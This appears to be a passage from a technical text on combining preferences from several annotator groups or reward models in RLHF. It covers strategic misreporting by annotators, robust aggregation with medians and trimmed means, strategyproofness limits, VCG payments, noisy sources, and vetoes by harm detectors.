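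The researchers applied the method to records of 5,700 people with multiple sclerosis. The sources were younger and older patients at Mass General Brigham, divided at the median age of 42, and patients at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Every six months for two years, a policy chose no disease-modifying drug, a standard one or a high-efficacy one. The reward was higher when patients reported less disability. The table shows each policy's estimated change from the treatment patients received and its value for the worst-off source on a scale from 0 to 4. The figures are averages over 50 random splits of the patients into training and test sets.

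| Policy | Mass General, younger | Mass General, older | Pittsburgh | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-robust | +3.0% | +2.0% | +3.8% | 3.20 |
| Average of the sources' estimates | −1.1% | +2.7% | +3.1% | 3.15 |
| All records pooled | −3.1% | −3.3% | −3.4% | 3.02 |

Averaging did best for older patients but left younger ones slightly worse off than their actual treatment did. The group-robust policy had a positive average change for all three sources and beat averaging on the worst source in 72% of the divisions. No patient followed any of these policies, so the values are estimates from past treatment, and stabilizing such estimates can bias them. A gap of 0.05 on a four-point scale is small enough for that bias to matter.

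## When one source is faulty or dishonest

Every rule so far uses the sources' scores as reported. But if B's users know how the developer combines the scores, they may get answers they prefer by reporting scores they don't believe. A broken reward model can also distort the combined scores by accident.

### Exaggerating and complaining

Under averaging, B's users gain by exaggerating. Doubling their scores makes the rule pick y2 instead of y1, so they get 8 instead of 0. Under policy-level max-min, they gain by lowering all their scores. If they lower them by 10 (8 would be enough), even their favourite response scores only −2, so B is the worst-off source under every policy. The rule then picks the best policy for B, which is to answer y2 every time.

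The table shows what B's users really get, judged by their true scores, without a KL penalty.

| Rule | Honest | Scores doubled | Scores lowered by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Response-level minimum | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Policy-level max-min | 4.44 | 3.08 | 8 |
| Minimax regret | 3.56 | 4.92 | 3.56 |

Doubling backfires under max-min, while minimax regret, like averaging, resists complaints but rewards exaggeration.

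People who supply only pairwise choices can't complain this way, because choices don't reveal the zero point of a person's scale. But they can exaggerate a slight preference by picking the same answer every time.

Pooled training ranks responses roughly by Borda count, so annotators can also gain from a different lie, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose three annotators rank y1 > y2 > y3 and two rank y2 > y1 > y3. With two points for first place and one for second, y1 beats y2 by 8 to 7. If the two annotators pretend to prefer y3 to y1, y1 drops to 6 points and y2 wins by 7 to 6.

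Capping the scores limits how much sources can exaggerate but doesn't remove the temptation to do it. Suppose the developer accepts only scores from 0 to 10, and both sources truly score y3 at 7. If both report honestly, the averages for y1, y2 and y3 are 5, 4 and 7, so y3 wins. A's users can make y1 win by reporting 0 for y3, which raises their true score for the winner from 7 to 10. If B's users respond by giving y2 a 10 and y3 a 0, y1 and y2 tie. A random choice between them gives A's users 5 on average and B's users 4, when honest reports would have given both 7.

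### Medians, trimmed means and limits on scores

A single source has to change its score by K points to move the average of K equally weighted sources by one point. If scores have no limit, it can always do so. When the lowest score is used instead of the average, one very low score is enough to rule out a response, so a source can determine which response is chosen by giving very low scores to all the others.

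In this example, two working reward models prefer the first response and a broken third model gives extreme scores.

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Working models | 7 and 6 | 3 and 4 |
| Broken model | −100 | 100 |
| Average | −29 | 35.7 |
| Minimum | −100 | 3 |
| Median | 6 | 4 |
| Average, scores capped at 0 and 10 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

Only the median picks the right response. Capping the scores shrinks the error, but two working models aren't enough to outweigh the broken one. Four working models would be enough if they favored the right response by the same average margin. A trimmed mean drops an equal number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. With three models and one score dropped at each end, it equals the median. With ten models, dropping two scores at each end protects against two broken models.

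The median works here because the two working models roughly agree. In the running example, A and B disagree. If we add a third source, C, the median for y3 is 4 whatever score C gives, but C can put the median for y1 anywhere from 0 to 10 and the median for y2 anywhere from 0 to 8. C can therefore make any of the three responses win.

Taking the median also means ignoring honest minorities. If 51% of sources score a response at 5 and the rest score it at −100, the median is 5. That is sensible if the low scores are errors, but not if they come from people the response would hurt.

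Another difficulty is that few people may score any particular response. In Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, the concern is items that no honest voter has scored, where a single malicious voter can set the median. Their regularised median is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + |z − s_1| + … + |z − s_n|

where s_1 to s_n are the scores. The first term pulls z towards zero, and no voter can move the result by more than L. With L = 1, one voter who reports 100 moves it from 0 to 1. Honest voters face the same limit, so if five people all score a response at 8, the result is only 5, and it takes eight of them to reach 8.

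Allouah and colleagues also propose a mean that clips scores far from this median and clips fewer of them as more people vote. If all scores lie between −10 and 10 and L = 1, it equals the ordinary mean once 80 people have voted. Preference datasets often have only a few annotators per response, far fewer than 80.

### The price of honest reports

Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting than by being honest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither averaging nor max-min is strategyproof. In its max-min example, response a is worth 1/2 to both annotators, while b is worth 3/4 to the first and 3/8 to the second. If both report honestly, the rule picks a. If the first annotator falsely claims to dislike a feature that a has and b lacks, the reported value of a drops to 0 and the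 rule picks b. If the policy can randomise, the lie makes it choose b 57% of the time, and the first annotator still gains.

A single dishonest annotator can also make the result of averaging much worse for everyone else. In the worst case, an annotator slightly prefers one response and gets it chosen by claiming to care intensely about a feature it has, though that feature matters to nobody. The policy switches to that response, and average welfare falls almost to zero. The example assumes that the other annotators' preferences are mild, with a combined strength no greater than the intensity one annotator may claim.

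However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof relies on a voting theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite and on Gibbard's extension of it to lotteries. If voters may have any preferences over many candidates, a strategyproof rule can only follow one voter, choose between two candidates fixed in advance, or choose at random among rules of these kinds.

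Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice has a total value of 9.9, but following any one annotator gives about 1. Choosing between a fixed pair of responses does no better unless the pair includes the second choice.

This result can be avoided if we restrict which preferences people may have. Suppose the developer is choosing only how warm the answers should be, from 0 to 10, and every source prefers levels closer to its own ideal. If the ideals are 2, 5 and 9 and the developer uses the median, the warmth is set to 5. The source whose ideal is 9 gains nothing by reporting 10, because the median stays at 5. Under averaging, the same false report would raise the warmth from 5.33 to 5.67.

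Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to rewards with several features:

1. Estimate how much each annotator values each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' values.
3. Judge each policy by the lowest value it could have, given the margins of error, and choose the best policy.

The guarantee assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that a policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The policy then depends only on whether the median annotator wants more or less of each feature. Annotators who disagree with the median can't change that direction by exaggerating, and those who agree have no reason to. Estimation errors leave some room for annotators to gain by lying, but the possible gain halves when each annotator labels four times as many comparisons.

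The bound on lost welfare has two parts. The first grows in proportion to the number of annotators and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each one labels, so ten times as many annotators would each need to label a hundred times as many comparisons to keep it constant. The second is the gap between the median and the mean, which the proof treats as vanishing when there are many annotators. That is true only if preferences are spread evenly around the mean. In the earlier example, where 70% favour an option by one point and 30% oppose it by ten, the median stays at 1 and the mean at −2.3 however many people take part. The claim that the method converges on the best policy therefore fails for populations with lopsided preferences.

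*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses between two responses at a time, either by a vote or by following one randomly chosen person. Both methods are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, because they count only which response a person prefers, not how strongly. Someone who lies about a pair can affect only the choice between those two responses, and only by making the one they like less more likely to win.

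The drawback is again that a majority with mild preferences overrides a minority with intense ones. In the worst case, following a randomly chosen person's preferences achieves almost none of the possible gain over choosing responses at random. On four real datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited because that pattern of preferences didn't arise.

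### Charging for influence

If the sources are organisations that share the cost of a model, the developer can charge them in a way that discourages lying. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that putting everyone's scores on the same scale doesn't stop lying, because a group can still gain by lowering the score of the response it likes least.

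The proposed solution is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which charges each group for the loss its presence causes the others. In the running example, without a KL penalty, honest reports lead to y1. B pays nothing, because A's users would get y1 anyway. A pays 8, which is what B's users lose by not getting y2, and keeps a net gain of 2. If B doubles its scores, the policy switches to y2 and B pays 10, which is what A's users lose. B's users value y2 at only 8, so they end up 2 worse off than if B had reported honestly.

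Sun and colleagues tested the payments on versions of Llama-2 7B in two tasks. In the first, one group favoured harmlessness and the other humour; in the second, the groups favoured different qualities in summaries. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or by marking down what the other group liked. Once payments were added, honesty was each group's best strategy in every case they tried.

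Calculating the payments exactly requires an extra training run for each group, with that group left out. Sun and colleagues suggest either using checkpoints saved during the main run, which takes almost no extra compute but weakens the guarantee, or stopping the extra runs early, which can make payments negative. The method works for sums of rewards but doesn't extend to max-min. It also requires groups to value responses in money, so richer groups may get more influence.

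### Sources that are merely imperfect

Most bad feedback probably comes from people who are careless or misinformed. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, ask when adding such sources helps. In each of K rounds, M sources compare the policy's output with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the policy's output may differ from an ideal judge's, but for every source these differences must sum to at most ω over all K rounds.

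Regret here is the total shortfall, over all rounds, in the policy's chance of beating the reference. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming that the learner knows how its environment behaves, their algorithm's regret is at most

√(K/M) + ω

Adding sources averages out the first term, which is random noise, but not the second, which is systematic error. With 10,000 rounds and ω = 50, going from one source to four lowers the bound from 150 to 100, but going from four to a hundred lowers it only to 60. Extra sources help most while ω is below about √(K/M).

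No algorithm can avoid the second term. Suppose one of two actions is better by ω/K per round, but every source answers at random. The sources stay within the limit, but the learner can't tell which action is better, so it has to guess and loses about ω/2 in total.

Simply pooling the labels can be far worse, with regret of up to about ω√K, or 5,000 in the example. The proposed algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to rounds in which its estimates are uncertain, rather than by identifying bad sources.

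The guarantee tolerates only very small errors. An ω of 50 over 10,000 rounds allows an average error of half a percentage point. A source that is always five points off reaches a total of 500 over the same rounds, and that total keeps growing. Because the same limit applies to every source, one very bad source makes the guarantee meaningless even if all the others are perfect.

It may be better to find the bad sources first. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and judging their reliability by how often they prefer the better model's answer. But a user with unusual tastes could look unreliable, and a strategic user could pass the test and lie elsewhere.

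Inconsistent ratings are another possible sign of a faulty source. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that the least consistent annotators in a dataset about harm also gave the most lenient ratings. Weighting all annotators equally would therefore make the reward model more permissive as well as noisier. But consistency doesn't prove honesty, since an annotator who always lies in the same direction is also consistent.

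### When one source should have a veto

Limiting each source's influence is a mistake if one source has information the others lack. Suppose nine reward models score an answer at 9, while a tenth, trained to recognise instructions for making poisons, scores it at 0. All ten score a refusal at 5. The answer's average score is 8.1 and its median is 9, so both rules favour the answer, and only the minimum favours the refusal. The average would also favour the refusal if the tenth model could score the answer at −100, but a cap on scores that limits a dishonest source would rule out that score too.

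Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how often the warning is right. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector flags 90% of dangerous answers and 1% of harmless ones. Then fewer than 1% of flagged answers are dangerous. If refusing a harmless request does one unit of harm, the veto is worthwhile only if a dangerous answer does more than about 111 units. That could easily justify a veto on instructions for making a poison, but not on a brusque tone.

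A veto is also easy to abuse. If B's users could veto any response, they would veto y1 and y3 to get y2. A veto is therefore easiest to justify when it covers a specific harm that the developer can check, and when blocking an answer leads to a refusal rather than to the answer the objector prefers.

Using several detectors makes a veto safer. If three detectors as accurate as the first made independent errors and any two could block an answer, they would catch 97% of dangerous answers and block only about 0.03% of harmless ones. If one of them were dishonest and objected to everything, they would block only about 2% of harmless answers, whereas taking the minimum score would block them all. These figures would be worse if the detectors shared errors.

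Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a limited veto for people rather than detectors. The developer maximises average welfare but guarantees everyone a minimum level. In the running example, guaranteeing B an average of 3 lets the policy answer y1 62.5% of the time and y2 otherwise, which lowers the overall average from 5 to about 4.6. B's users could still cheat by reporting every score 5 points lower, since only y2 would then meet the guarantee.

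Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare against a random choice between the two responses, so adding a constant to all of someone's scores has no effect. People could still lie about which responses harm them. In data from 2,387 annotators of chatbot answers, the loss from guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare came from a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below it. A developer can't tell from the scores alone whether people like these have the most to lose or are the least honest.
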